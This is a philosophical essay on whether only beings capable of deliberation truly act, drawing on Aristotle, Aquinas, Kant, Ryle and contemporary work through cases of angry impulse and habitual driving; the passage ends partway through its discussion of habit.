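# Acting and Merely Behaving: Deliberation, Habit and the Criteria for Agency

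## What is being asked, and the claim that only deliberators act

The philosophy of action studies what people do, as distinct from what happens to them. Ludwig Wittgenstein posed its best-known question in §621 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953): what is left if we subtract the fact that a person's arm goes up from the fact that the person raises it? A spasm might produce the same movement, and so might a nurse lifting the arm while the person sleeps, but in neither case does the person raise it.

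An *action* is something an agent does, as opposed to something that happens in or to it. The verb "do" is too broad to mark this distinction by itself. As an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person who coughs, blinks, blushes or thrashes in a seizure has in a weak sense done these things, while being passive throughout. This report uses *mere behaviour* for any movement or output of a living thing or machine that is not action, however intricate it is.

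The line between acting and merely behaving can be drawn in more than one place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* starts with a fire burning a log, where the fire is active and the log passive. Ants building a nest, or a cat stalking a bird, act in a sense in which the fire does not. A long tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle also separates what animals do from what human beings do intentionally, such as making a phone call or protesting an injustice. Someone who asks whether the cat acts may have either boundary in mind, and much of the disagreement is over whether the second should count as the boundary of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and adds that beings incapable of intentional action seem to have genuine agency too.

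*Acting for a reason* is doing something in the light of a consideration the agent takes to favour it. *Deliberation* is working out what to do by weighing considerations for and against possible actions. A woman who takes an umbrella because it is raining acts for a reason, but she deliberates only if she weighs the rain against something else, such as the nuisance of carrying the umbrella all day, and decides on that basis.

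### Two modern answers

Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson gave the two accounts that shaped the modern philosophy of action. Both held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, but they disagreed about what acting for a reason is.

Anscombe's test, in *Intention* (1957), is whether the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for a reason for acting, applies to what a person is doing. A man asked why he is moving a lever up and down may say that he is pumping water to the house. If he is asked why he jumped when the door slammed, he can only mention what startled him, which is a cause of his jumping but not a reason for it, so the question doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply if he did not know he was doing the thing. It does apply if he answers "no particular reason", because he accepts the question and is saying only that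 he had no particular reason. The test applies to an action under a description. If the water is poisoned without his knowledge, the same arm movement is intentional under the description "pumping water" but unintentional under the description "poisoning the household".

Davidson, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), took a reason to be a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it, and argued that the reason explains the action by causing it. His main argument is hard to answer. Suppose a man has promised to visit his aunt and also hopes that she will leave him her house. He has two reasons to go, but he may have gone only because of the promise. Something must make that explanation true, and Davidson proposed that the first reason caused the visit and the second did not. But a desire and a belief can also cause a movement that is not intentional. In one of Davidson's own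 examples, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens, but he does not let go on purpose. Davidson concluded that reasons must cause an action "in the right way", and philosophers have never agreed on what the right way is.

Neither account, as outlined here, requires deliberation. The woman with the umbrella passes both tests without deliberating. Whether the cat passes depends on whether cats have reasons, or beliefs and desires of the kind Davidson had in mind. The older and more restrictive claim examined here is that only a being able to deliberate can act in the strict sense, and that such a being acts even when it does something on impulse or from habit.

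### Aristotle on children, animals and choice

The claim descends from a few remarks by Aristotle. In the *Eudemian Ethics* he holds that "man alone among animals initiates certain conduct" (1222b, in the standard page numbering of his works). He gives his reason in a later discussion of acting under force (1224a). A stone thrown upwards moves by force, because something outside drives it against its own impulse to fall. So does an animal that someone drags away from its food. Animals live by appetite alone, so their case is simple. Adult human beings have both appetite and reason, and the two can disagree, which raises the question of whether people who hold themselves back from a pleasure act under force. Aristotle says they do not, because both impulses are their own.

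While setting up the puzzle, he remarks that only human beings past a certain age act in the proper sense. "We do not speak of a child as acting", he writes, nor of a wild animal, "but only a person who has attained to acting by rational calculation".

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* contains two remarks that seem hard to reconcile. In Book 6 he argues that perception does not originate action, because "the lower animals have perception but no share in action" (1139a). But in Book 3 he says that "both children and the lower animals share in voluntary action, but not in choice" (1111b). Part of the conflict comes from W. D. Ross's translation, which adds the word "action" to the second remark where the Greek has only "the voluntary".

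Distinguishing the voluntary from the chosen eases the rest of the conflict. For Aristotle, what someone does is *voluntary* if its source is in the agent and the agent is aware of the particular circumstances. *Choice* is narrower. It is a desire, reached by deliberation, for something in one's own power. A dog that trots to its bowl does so voluntarily, since nothing pushes it and it is aware of the bowl, but it has not chosen to go. Aristotle argues that people also act voluntarily when they act from anger or appetite, since otherwise no animal or child would do anything voluntarily, a conclusion he rejects.

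On whether animals act, Müller (2015) argues in *Aristotle on Agency and Responsibility in the Eudemian Ethics* that Aristotle uses "action" in two senses. Action in the strict sense requires reasoning, so only rational beings are capable of it. In the broad sense non-rational animals act too, and Aristotle does apply *praxis* (action) to them in *Parts of Animals*. On this reading, Aristotle denies at 1224a that children and beasts act in the strict sense, but they can still act in the broad sense and behave voluntarily.

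In a 2012 paper, David Charles took the opposite view of the *Eudemian Ethics*. He argued that because Aristotle reserves action for human beings there, Aristotle reserves the voluntary for them too. The text gives Charles some support. Aristotle compares force on animals to force on stones, and he says that a stone falling by its own impulse does not fall voluntarily. Müller replies that the comparison covers only what opposes the force, which in each case is a single kind of impulse. A stone falls because it is a stone, and any other stone of the same size and shape would fall the same way. Many animals, however, learn, and so acquire impulses that others of their species lack. When an animal follows such an impulse, the explanation has to mention that individual, and Müller counts what it does as voluntary. He calls what an animal does instinctual when the impulse is common to the whole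 species.

In his example, a slow, dense crowd pushes a man called Balder down a street he does not want to walk down. Balder takes the steps himself, but involuntarily. If there were no crowd and he just felt like walking that way, he would be walking voluntarily. He would not need to reason to do this, and a child or a dog can also feel like going down a street.

The example shows that a usable notion of the voluntary need not require reasoning. It is less certain that the *Eudemian Ethics* uses this notion, because the passage does not divide impulses into fixed and acquired ones. That division is Müller's reconstruction, and he presents the resulting position as one that the text allows and gives some reason to ascribe to Aristotle. The *Nicomachean Ethics* certainly uses such a notion, since Aristotle explicitly says there that animals share in the voluntary.

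Müller thinks the dispute is about more than a word, even though animals do things and their doings are their own. An animal's doings can succeed or fail, and an owner can praise or scold the animal to get more or less of the same. A rational agent is open to a different kind of praise and blame, for being, and having become, the sort of individual who does such things. Someone can work on her own character and way of life only by reasoning. The strict sense of "action" would then apply to the doings of beings who can be responsible for what they are like.

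Thomas Aquinas took up the same question in the thirteenth century, in an article of the *Summa Theologiae* headed *Whether there is anything voluntary in irrational animals?* One of the objections he lists to his own view quotes the eighth-century theologian John of Damascus, or Damascene, who wrote that animals "act not; rather are they acted upon". Aquinas sets against it Aristotle's remark that children and animals share in the voluntary.

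Aquinas solves this by distinguishing two grades of the voluntary, according to how well the agent knows its end. An animal apprehends what it is after, but does not know it *as* an end or grasp how its own movements relate to it. It therefore pursues the thing at once, without deliberating, and its actions are only imperfectly voluntary. A human being knows the end as an end, can deliberate about it and how to reach it, and so can pursue it or not. Aquinas traces a man's mastery over his actions to "his being able to deliberate about them". Because reason is open to opposite conclusions while it deliberates, the will can choose either course.

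### The capacity condition and the connection condition

Aquinas says that agents must be "able to deliberate", which is much more plausible than saying that every act follows an episode of deliberation. Aristotle did not hold the second view. He describes acts done on the spur of the moment as voluntary but not chosen, and he insists that what a man does from anger or appetite is his own action. He also observes that nobody deliberates about how to form the letters of the alphabet, since nobody is in doubt about it, and writing is surely something people do.

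Requiring deliberation before every intentional act also threatens a regress. Deliberating is itself something a person does intentionally, so it too would need prior deliberation, and no one could ever begin. Price (2016), in *Choice and Action in Aristotle*, takes Aristotle to have seen this and to have treated deliberation as an intentional activity that is "not itself the product of any prior stretch of deliberation".

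A more defensible claim, called the *capacity condition* here, is that only a being able to deliberate can act, whether or not it deliberates on a given occasion. Bobzien (2014), in *Choice and Moral Responsibility in Nicomachean Ethics iii 1-5*, reads Aristotle in much this way. She writes that action "requires the agent to have a reasoning capacity", and that this is why people do not say that toddlers or animals perform actions.

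Some of the evidence supports a stronger reading. Müller himself at one point takes 1224a to require that one do things from reasoning in order to act. And shortly after the remark about the lower animals in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle names choice as the origin of action. If he meant this without exception, no unchosen act would count as action, and a man's sudden blow would be mere behaviour, just like a dog's bite. But the weaker reading fits the wording of 1224a better. One translation describes a person who "has attained to" acting by calculation, and Müller's describes someone who "can already" act through reasoning. Both phrases refer to a stage of life that a person has reached.

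The capacity condition still has an awkward consequence. Suppose a man and a dog both lunge for a piece of meat as it slides off a table, and neither deliberates. Under this condition, the man acts and the dog merely behaves, although the two lunges and their causes may be very similar. A critic will ask how a power the man did not use can make a difference to what he did. A defender has to reply that the power was still engaged in some way. For instance, the man could have held back, and other people can sensibly ask him why he did not. Whether an unused power can make this difference is probably the main point of disagreement about the capacity condition.

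The condition is also silent about which of a deliberator's movements are acts. The man who lunges for the meat can deliberate, but he also sneezes, and later he digests. Müller uses digestion to make a similar point about Aristotle: digesting an apple is a change that originates in the eater, but she does not control it, and it comes about through her nature and not through her agency as an individual. So anyone who accepts the capacity condition needs a second requirement, the *connection condition*: this particular movement must stand in the right relation to the capacity to deliberate. (Neither label is standard in the literature. Both are coined here.)

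It is hard to say what the right relation is, and the phrase leaves much the same thing unexplained as Davidson's "in the right way". One might require that the movement result from deliberation, but that brings back the implausible claim. One might instead require that the person could have stopped the movement by thinking better of it, or that she could give her reason if asked. Or it might be enough that the movement carries out something she decided on long ago. The sneeze gets the same classification under all these proposals, but the classification may differ for a man in a rage or a driver whose mind is elsewhere.

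What deliberation covers also matters. "We deliberate not about ends but about means", Aristotle writes. A doctor takes healing as given and works out what would bring it about, then what would bring *that* about, until he reaches something he can do now. If he finds that a step is impossible, for example because it requires money he cannot get, he gives up the search. "Means" is slightly too narrow a word for this, and Price prefers to speak of what contributes to an end, as walking contributes to keeping well. He also stresses that a chooser compares her option with the alternatives she is passing over, as well as looking ahead to her goal.

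On Aristotle's account, a being can deliberate without questioning its ends. Aquinas also expects a deliberator to know the end as an end, and to deliberate about it as well as the means. An animal or a machine could meet Aristotle's description more easily than Aquinas's, so two people who both accept the capacity condition may still disagree about who or what satisfies it.

In an ordinary deliberate act, the agent can deliberate, does deliberate, has a reason and controls the movement. The cases that follow, from an angry blow to a language model that operates tools, are included because each lacks, or may lack, at least one of these features.

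## An act of anger: acting on impulse

A man is quarrelling with his wife in their kitchen. She says something that stings, and he picks up a plate and smashes it on the floor. He doesn't stop to think or weigh the relief against the mess. If she asks him a minute later why he did it, he may say only that he was furious.

He clearly acted when he smashed the plate. He knew what he was holding, he threw it at the floor and not at her, and he would probably have held back if their daughter had walked in. English law treats much worse cases similarly. Someone who kills after losing self-control may have a partial defence, which reduces murder to manslaughter, but he is still guilty of a killing.

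The man did not deliberate, though, so his case refutes the view that every action comes from an episode of deliberation. It may not refute weaker ones. Aquinas comes close to the strong view in one place. As Ally (2025) explains in *Action, Reason and Will*, he separates "human acts", which come from reasoned deliberation, from "acts of man", such as absent-mindedly rubbing one's chin. Taken literally, the distinction makes smashing the plate an act of man too. Aquinas did not want that result. Later in the *Summa Theologiae* he argues that passion excuses a person completely only when it takes away the use of reason altogether. Short of that, he thinks, an angry person can still turn his thoughts elsewhere or stop the passion from having its effect.

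According to the capacity condition, only a being able to deliberate can act. The case is consistent with this condition because the man is able to deliberate. But the condition's defenders still have to explain how this ability is relevant to what he did with the plate, since he did not deliberate.

### Leaving deliberation out

A defender can start from the word "impulsive". It seems to describe the man by something he failed to do, and this suggests an argument:

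1. To act impulsively is to act without deliberation that was open to one.
2. Only a being that can deliberate can omit deliberation that was open to it.
3. Therefore only a being that can deliberate can act impulsively.

Premise 2 relies on the difference between omitting something and merely lacking it. Aristotle draws a similar distinction in the *Categories*, where he says that a thing is blind only if it is of a kind that naturally has sight. A stone therefore isn't blind, even though it cannot see. Likewise, a dog that snaps at a hand lacks deliberation but does not omit it. Bobzien limits refraining in a comparable way in her account of Aristotle, on which a person refrains from an action only if she could have considered doing it. The premise also assumes that deliberating is something a person can do or leave undone. The blog Atheist Ethicist (2018), summarising an argument that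 deliberation is itself an action, compares it in this respect to making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

Premise 1 is less secure. Psychologists call a rat impulsive when it takes one food pellet now instead of waiting for several, and they do not mean that it failed to think first. The defender can fairly reply that this is a different sense of "impulsive", which refers to a preference for early rewards. But that reply makes premise 1 a stipulation about one sense of the word, and a stipulation probably cannot settle what the man in the kitchen did.

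Even if both premises are granted, they support a weaker conclusion than they seem to, because Premise 1 already describes the impulsive man as *acting*. If we replace "act" with "do something", in the weak sense in which coughing and blinking are also things people do, then it follows only that the word "impulsive" applies to things deliberators do. Similarly, only someone on guard duty can fall asleep at his post, but it doesn't follow that falling asleep is an action. The duty he neglected explains why we describe his sleep as we do and why we blame him for it, but falling asleep is still something that happened to him.

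Aquinas gives the example of a helmsman who stops steering, so that the ship sinks. We attribute the sinking to him, provided that he could have steered and ought to have. His omission makes him answerable for the sinking, but the sinking is not something he does in the way that steering is. Similarly, the angry man's failure to deliberate might make him answerable for the broken plate without making the smashing an action. A man who skips his epilepsy medicine and then breaks a plate in a seizure is also answerable for the plate, though his breaking it was not an action.

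The argument shows that the act is rightly called "impulsive", and that this word implicitly refers to deliberation. This answers anyone who thinks deliberation must be irrelevant to any act done without it. But to show that the smashing is an action, the defender must also explain how the man's power to deliberate bears on this movement of his arm, as the connection condition requires.

Another difficulty is that the phrase "open to one" is ambiguous. The man is able to deliberate in the sense that he does it every day, but he may not have been able to do it at that moment, in that temper. The capacity condition needs only the general ability, but premise 1 seems to need the opportunity as well, since nobody omits what he had no chance of doing.

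The two may not coincide in some people with antisocial or borderline personality disorder, whose impulsiveness is persistent and pervasive. Ayob (2020), in *Agency in the absence of reason-responsiveness*, argues that the impulsive acts of one subgroup of these people are not voluntary actions. She disagrees with Hanna Pickard and argues that the opposite view depends on too coarse a notion of the voluntary. Bergner (1990), in *Impulsive Action and Impulsive Persons*, treats impulsive behaviour in general as a special case of rational, intentional action, in which people act on whatever they have stronger reason to act on. He thinks this account also suggests better courses of psychotherapy. If the acts Ayob describes are not voluntary because these people have no real chance to deliberate at the time, premise 1 oddly implies that some of the most impulsive people do not act impulsively.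 A defender of the premise could avoid this by taking "open to one" to mean that one has the general ability to deliberate, but then it is much less clear that anyone has omitted anything.

### Aristotle's impetuous person

In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes a person very like the man with the plate when discussing lack of self-control (*akrasia*), which is roughly doing what one knows to be worse because of pleasure or emotion. He distinguishes two kinds. The weak person deliberates, reaches a conclusion and then fails to stand by it. The impetuous person follows his emotion because he has not deliberated. Aristotle thinks this happens most to keen and excitable people, who are so quick or feel so violently that they "do not wait for the argument".

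He also suggests that they could have prepared. He claims that people who tickle someone else first are not ticklish when their own turn comes, and that a person who sees an emotion coming and rouses his reasoning in advance can likewise resist it. So the man in the kitchen may have had a chance to deliberate. He may have had no time to think between his wife's remark and the plate, but he may have known for years how this quarrel goes, and he could have left the room.

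Earlier in the same book Aristotle says that animals cannot lack self-control, because they have no universal judgements, only imagination and memory of particular things. This is close to the conclusion about impulsiveness, but he has a better reason for it than the meaning of a word. A dog that steals a sausage has no general view of how to live that the theft could conflict with, whereas the impetuous man has such a view but acts without consulting it.

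Anger, for Aristotle, is also nearer to reason than appetite is. He compares it to a hasty servant who runs off before hearing the whole of an order, and to a dog that barks at a knock before finding out whether a friend is at the door. Reason or imagination reports an insult, and the angry man at once concludes, as if he had reasoned it out, that he must fight back. Appetite needs only the report that something is pleasant. The comparison gives the angry act a connection with reason that an omission alone could not give it, since the anger is a hurried response to something the man has understood, or thinks he has. (That one of the two comparisons is with a dog is a little awkward for anyone who wants to use the passage to separate men from dogs.)

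Aristotle holds people responsible for such acts but judges them leniently. Anyone would think worse of a man who hit someone without being angry than of one who did so in anger, he writes, for what would the first man do if he *were* angry? This fits his view that sudden acts are voluntary but not chosen. In Book 5 he says that someone who knowingly harms another in anger, without deliberating, does an injustice but is not thereby an unjust man. The harm reveals less about his character than one he had chosen would.

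### Kant on incentives and maxims

Immanuel Kant gives a reason, which the argument from omission lacked, for thinking that an impulse in a free being leads to action only by way of the agent. For Kant, an *incentive* is something that can move a person to act, such as anger or respect for duty. A *maxim* is the rule that a person acts on, for instance "When someone humiliates me, I hit back." In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant holds that an incentive can determine a free being to act only insofar as that being has taken it up into a maxim. Henry Allison named this the Incorporation Thesis and made it central to his reading of Kant in *Kant's Theory of Freedom* (1990).

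On this view, the man throws the plate because he treats his fury, or the remark that provoked it, as sufficient grounds for throwing it. The fury alone does not move his arm. He can treat it as grounds without pausing over the rule or putting it into words. Kant does not think animals treat their impulses as grounds. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he says that sensuous impulses necessitate animals' choices but affect human choice without necessitating it.

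If the thesis is true, it strengthens the capacity condition by explaining why the impulsive man acts and the angry dog does not. It also supplies a connection condition, that an action must express a maxim, which rules out a sneeze. But it is hard to tell whether the thesis is true of a given act, because no obvious test would distinguish a man who took up his anger in an instant from one whose anger simply moved him.

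Kant's own account of anger adds to the problem. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he classes it as an *affect*, a feeling that comes before reflection and makes reflection difficult or impossible. If the man could not reflect, it is unclear when he adopted the maxim. A Kantian might answer that he adopted it long ago and never revised it, which is plausible for a man who has smashed plates before, but less so for one who has never done anything like it and is appalled at himself. Or the Kantian might say that the thesis describes how we have to regard people when we hold them responsible, rather than a psychological event. This reading is easier to defend, but it assumes that smashing the plate was the man's action, so it cannot also prove that it was.

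### Additive and transformative accounts of rationality

In *Additive Theories of Rationality*, Matthew Boyle (2012) tries to explain more directly what difference an unused capacity makes. He rejects *additive* theories, which first explain perception and desire without mentioning reasons, and then add a separate capacity to monitor and regulate what perception and desire produce. On such a theory, an angry man has much the same anger as an angry dog, plus this further capacity. He doesn't use the capacity in the quarrel, so only what he shares with the dog is at work, and there seems to be no good ground for calling the result an action in the man and mere behaviour in the dog.

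Boyle raises two objections, each modelled on a problem for Descartes' division between mind and body. The Interaction Problem is to explain how a power of reason that is independent of desire could affect desire in the right way. If the man learns that his wife was quoting a line from a film, he may stop being angry. An additive theory seems better suited to explaining a different case, in which his anger persists and he suppresses it. The Unity Problem is to explain why the man should call the angry creature "I". If his reason only oversees an animal's desires, he ought to say that *it* got angry and broke a plate, and apologise for it as an owner apologises for a dog.

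The alternative is a *transformative* theory, on which rationality is human beings' "distinctive manner of having powers" (Boyle, quoted in McLear 2022, *Rationality*), rather than one more power added to the animal ones. The man's anger differs from a dog's because he is angry at a slight. He takes his wife to have said something unfair, he can be wrong about that, and the two of them can argue about it afterwards. His ability to think about reasons has shaped the anger even though he did not think before he threw the plate.

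McLear separates three commitments in this view. The first is that rational capacities are not simply added to an independent stock of non-rational ones. The second is that a rational animal's capacities to sense, desire and feel are either rational themselves or depend on its rational capacities to be what they are. The third is that having rational capacities affects when the others are exercised and what content those exercises have. Together they imply that "wants the fruit" means something different when said of a human being than when said of an ape. McLear argues that Kant accepted only a moderate version, without the second commitment, though several philosophers have read him as holding all three. In the moderate version, rationality makes its difference through the control of attention. In the quarrel, that would be the man's power to turn his mind away from the insult, which Aquinas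 thought an angry person usually still had.

The moderate version seems enough for the case of anger, and it avoids a problem with the stronger one. An abstract for a talk at Washington University in St. Louis, *Transformative Theories of Rationality*, argues that other animals cannot be said to perceive anything unless "perceive" means exactly the same for them as it does for rational animals. The same could be said about wanting and being angry. Defenders of the capacity condition are happy to deny that dogs act in the strict sense, but few would want to deny that dogs get angry.

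Neither version fully supports the capacity condition. Resenting an unfair remark takes a grasp of fairness and of what people mean by their words, but it is not obvious that the ability to *deliberate* is what makes human anger different. Boyle's later work strengthens this doubt. Roessler reports in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge* that Boyle's *Transparency and Reflection* treats a basic kind of self-awareness as essential to the human mind, and the capacity for reflection as a further accomplishment. Roessler calls this an "additive" element and questions whether it fits with the rest of Boyle's view. If deliberation belongs with the further accomplishment, then something else transforms human anger, and a being might have the transformed kind of anger before it could deliberate.

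The account also works better for anger than for simpler impulses. When a man lunges for a piece of meat sliding off a table, his impulse contains much less that reason could have shaped.

### Ryle's regress and what deliberation is for

Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) contains a famous modern version of the regress that Price finds Aristotle avoiding. Ryle attacked the idea that doing something intelligently means first consulting a rule or plan and then carrying it out. Consulting a plan is itself something people do intelligently or stupidly. If its intelligence had to come from an earlier act of consulting, that act would need another before it, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that people do some things intelligently without planning them first.

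The same regress arises if we replace consulting a plan with deliberating, and it refutes the claim that every action results from deliberation. It does not affect the capacity condition, which allows someone to start deliberating without first deliberating about whether to do so. The argument from omission depends on this possibility, because it assumes that the man could simply have stopped and thought.

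Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder extend the regress argument in "Deliberation and Acting for Reasons" (2012). They point out that people deliberate for reasons, as when a woman thinks hard about a job offer because a lot depends on it. If an earlier deliberation makes her thinking a case of acting for a reason, Ryle's regress starts again. They argue that the same problem arises for the view that an act is done for a reason when the person could have deliberated her way to it. That possible deliberation would itself have to be done for reasons, which would require yet another possible deliberation. They conclude that people must be able to act for reasons through processes that are not deliberative, and that deliberation is a tool for improving this ability.

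This argument does apply to the capacity condition, or at least to the most natural motive for holding it. If each possible deliberation counts as acting for a reason because of another, nothing has yet explained why any of them counts. A defender might reply that an infinite series of possible deliberations is harmless because it takes up no time and so would not stop anyone from acting, but this does not provide the missing explanation. Anyone who thinks that the man acts for a reason *because* he could have deliberated therefore needs a different account.

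The capacity condition might still be true, since the processes that let a creature respond to reasons may occur only in creatures that can also deliberate. Arpaly and Schroeder's argument does not rule this out, but a defender of the condition needs a separate reason to believe it. Müller's reading of Aristotle suggests that the defender could instead tie the strict sense of "action" to responsibility for one's own character. The condition would then pick out what a certain kind of responsible being does, but it would not explain how acting for a reason is possible.

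Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (2001) gives some reason to doubt that the processes and the ability always go together. He thinks that some purposive acts happen because they are in fact reasonable, whether or not the agent is aware of any reasons, while others happen partly because the agent takes them to be reasonable. For example, someone sees the last bus about to leave and starts running. She may feel only dismay at the prospect of missing it, without thinking about reaching the stop in time or hoping that the driver will see her and wait. Butterfill finds this unreflective kind of purposive action in infants, dogs and rats as well as in adults.

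Butterfill sorts actions into kinds by the type of explanation each one calls for. This challenges the capacity condition, because the sorting depends on what produced the particular act rather than on what else the agent can do. If the same type of explanation fits a woman running for a bus and a dog running for a ball, her additional powers do not make her running a different kind of action. Boyle would reply that the same type of explanation never fits both. Butterfill's view seems more natural for running after something, as opposed to resenting an insult.

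### Acts done for no further reason

Smashing a plate, though, is probably not a reasonable way of achieving anything. Rosalind Hursthouse drew attention to acts of this kind in "Arational Actions" (1991). Her examples include jumping for joy and kicking a car that won't start. In another, a woman in a wave of hatred gouges out the eyes in a photograph of her enemy, though she does not believe that she is hurting anyone.

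An act is *arational* in Hursthouse's sense if it is intentional, the agent does not do it for a reason, and she would not have done it without an emotion whose hold on her explains the act as well as anything else does. She does not do it for a reason in the sense that no true statement of the form "she did it in order to..." shows what she saw in it. Smashing the plate was arational if the man was not trying to frighten his wife or end the argument.

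Hursthouse's main target was the view, common to Anscombe and Davidson, that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. Ally is among those who still defend it. Michael Smith replied to her in 1998 that a desire and a belief are always available to supply the reason. Here, the man wants to smash the plate and believes that flinging it at the floor is a way to do so. This preserves Davidson's formula, but Hursthouse was asking what the man saw in smashing the plate, and Smith's reply doesn't answer that. Anscombe can perhaps accommodate the case more easily, since on her test a man who says "no particular reason" has accepted the question "Why?".

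The people in Hursthouse's cases can all deliberate, so the cases are no objection to the capacity condition. They are further evidence against the claim that every action comes from deliberation, since someone who deliberates settles on an act in view of something that favours it. They also count against one version of the connection condition, on which a movement is an action if the agent could give her reason for it when asked. The man can explain the smashing by saying "I was furious", but he has not then named anything he thought was good about it, and he may have thought nothing was.

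A better proposal for the connection condition is that the man could have stopped if he had thought better of it. This could be true even if he had no reason for what he did, and it seems to be roughly what his wife means when she tells him that he should have controlled himself.

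## The driver on the usual road: acting from habit

The man in the kitchen was attending to the plate, but people who act from habit are often thinking about something else, so it is less clear what it would mean for them to stop by thinking better of what they are doing. People also act from habit much of the time. Bermúdez and Felletti (2021), in *Introduction*, quote William James's guess that ninety-nine hundredths of human activity is habitual, and they add that habit would still be pervasive if he was wrong by half. In diary studies published in 2002, Wendy Wood and her colleagues asked people to note every hour what they were doing. Between a third and a half of the entries described things the person did almost every day in the same circumstances.

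A woman drives home from work by the road she has used for six years. She spends the journey going over an argument with her manager. She changes gear, waits at a red light and turns left at the church, and afterwards she remembers none of it. On the way a child steps off the kerb, and she brakes. On Thursday she means to stop at a chemist's, but drives past it and realises only when she pulls up outside her house.

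Most people would say that she drove home, braked, and drove past the chemist's by mistake, and they would hold her responsible for all three. (The legal defence of automatism, which can excuse a driver whose movements were involuntary, requires far more than a wandering mind.) But she did not deliberate about any of them, and she hardly noticed at least two of them, so it is unclear what makes them acts.

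### Drill and training

Ryle denies that people must consult a plan before they can do something intelligently, but he still distinguishes habits from intelligent capacities. He says we build up habits by drill, which imposes repetition, and intelligent capacities by training, which also uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgement. In a habit, "one performance is a replica of its predecessors", whereas a skilled person modifies each performance in the light of earlier ones. Someone acting from pure habit pays no attention to what he is doing, and may not know afterwards that he has done it.

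In *Habit*, Tsai (2022) turns these remarks into a definition. An acquired disposition is a habit if and only if its exercises are repeated, automatic and uniform, and a skill if and only if they are modified, mindful and multiform. On this definition, there are no intelligent habits.

The woman's drive does not fit this definition well. It is repeated and more or less automatic, but the traffic is different every evening and she adjusts to it. Nathan Brett made the same objection in 1981, using the example of a man who walks down a street from habit but still steps around kerbs and other pedestrians. Brett also pointed out that a dentist can make a habit of washing his hands with great care, so habits need not be inattentive.

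Ryle's own example of a habit, smoking, also causes him trouble. Miyahara and Robertson object in *The Pragmatic Intelligence of Habits* that habitual smokers do much more than light up on cue. They want to smoke, think about smoking and do whatever it takes to get a cigarette. Ryle himself allows that a smoker does not smoke at funerals, and in *Correcting Ryle's Mistake*, Huffermann (2024) finds it hard to see why this restraint should not count as intelligent. Huffermann's main argument is that no action exactly replicates an earlier one. He cites the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein, who recorded the movements of professional blacksmiths in 1930. The hammer followed much the same path from one blow to the next, but the angles of the men's joints varied a good deal.

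Bernstein's finding is weaker evidence against Ryle than it looks, because two actions can be alike in the respect that matters even if the joints move differently. As Douskos (2018) explains in *Deliberation and Automaticity in Habitual Acts*, this is possible because an act is habitual only under some descriptions. A man may habitually take a certain route home, although he changes lanes and gears at different points each time. Tsai defends Ryle with a similar distinction between a habit of starting a sequence of actions and a habit that governs each step. The woman takes this road out of habit, and she drives along it with skill.

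This is probably the best version of Ryle's view, but it counts very little of the drive as blind habit, perhaps only the left turn at the church. It also leaves open whether that turn is an act. Ryle was distinguishing intelligent from unintelligent performances and not, as Huffermann notes, intentional actions from mere movements. An unintelligent performance can still be an act, as when a soldier presents arms exactly as he did yesterday.

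### Repeated, automatic and under control

In *Habits in Action*, Bill Pollard (2002) describes three features of habitual action. The person has done this kind of thing repeatedly. She does it automatically, without deliberating about it or trying to do it. And she is responsible for it because it is under her control, in the sense that she can intervene. She cannot stop her leg from moving when a doctor strikes her knee in the right place, or stop her heart by wishing to, but she can override a habit for a good reason or on a whim. A British driver who stays on the left after leaving the ferry at Calais cannot escape blame by pleading habit.

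The left turn has all three marks. The woman has made it over a thousand times without thinking, and if she saw a "road closed" sign, she would drive straight on instead of turning.

Pollard's more surprising claim is that many habitual acts are rational even though the agent does not do them for a reason. Davidson's influence has led philosophers to treat "rational action" and "action done for a reason" as the same thing, which Pollard thinks takes deliberate action as the only model. He considers whether the habit itself, or the circumstances, might be the agent's reason, and concludes that habitual actions are not done for reasons. The woman turns left without treating "I always turn left here" as a reason to do so. Pollard still wants to call such acts rational, and his essay *The Rationality of Habitual Actions* connects this with responsibility, since only a rational being can be personally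 answerable for its conduct.

This helps a defender of the capacity condition, since it explains how an act can belong to a rational agent without any reasoning behind it. But Pollard may be too quick to abandon reasons. "To get home" seems a good answer to why she turned left, and it mentions neither her habit nor the church. His claim is more convincing for habits that serve no evident purpose, such as always putting on the left shoe first.

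Douskos has two objections to Pollard's account. The first is that it fits skills as well as habits. A pianist's fingering is also repeated, automatic and under her control, but it would be odd to say that she plays a Chopin study out of habit. A skill is something a person can use when she wants to, whereas a habit inclines her to do a particular thing in particular circumstances. Knowing how to drive does not incline the woman to drive anywhere. Felletti (2023), in *Habitual Actions and Intentionality*, similarly distinguishes driving as such, which exercises a skill, from driving to work as part of a morning routine, which is a typical habitual action.

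The second objection is to automaticity. Douskos starts from three minimal conditions for having a habit of doing something in certain circumstances: a person must be disposed to do it in those circumstances, must have done it in them often enough, and must be disposed to do it *because* she has done it so often. None of these conditions excludes deliberation, and he argues that a habit can explain an act in several ways, some of which involve deliberating. Brett's dentist might stop before each appointment, consider what he is doing, and wash his hands because he has decided to, and washing them would still be his habit.

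Some of this disagreement may be about what "from habit" means. If the woman checks the traffic report, compares two routes and picks the usual one, Pollard can say that she has a habit of taking this road but is not taking it out of habit tonight. Douskos has a stronger case when habit influences the deliberation itself. The woman might compare the two routes every evening and never think of the train because she has driven for so many years. Her choice would then be both deliberate and habitual, so we cannot simply classify acts as one or the other, and a habitual act need not be a lesser kind of act than a deliberate one.

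### "I'm going home"

Psychologists usually define habits as learned responses that familiar cues trigger directly and that do not adjust to short-term changes in a person's goals. Kalis and Ometto (2019), in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, give the example of a runner who reaches for her running shoes at nine every morning, even the morning after badly injuring her knee. If the clock, rather than her present goals, caused her to reach for the shoes, it is hard to see how she could have done so for a reason.

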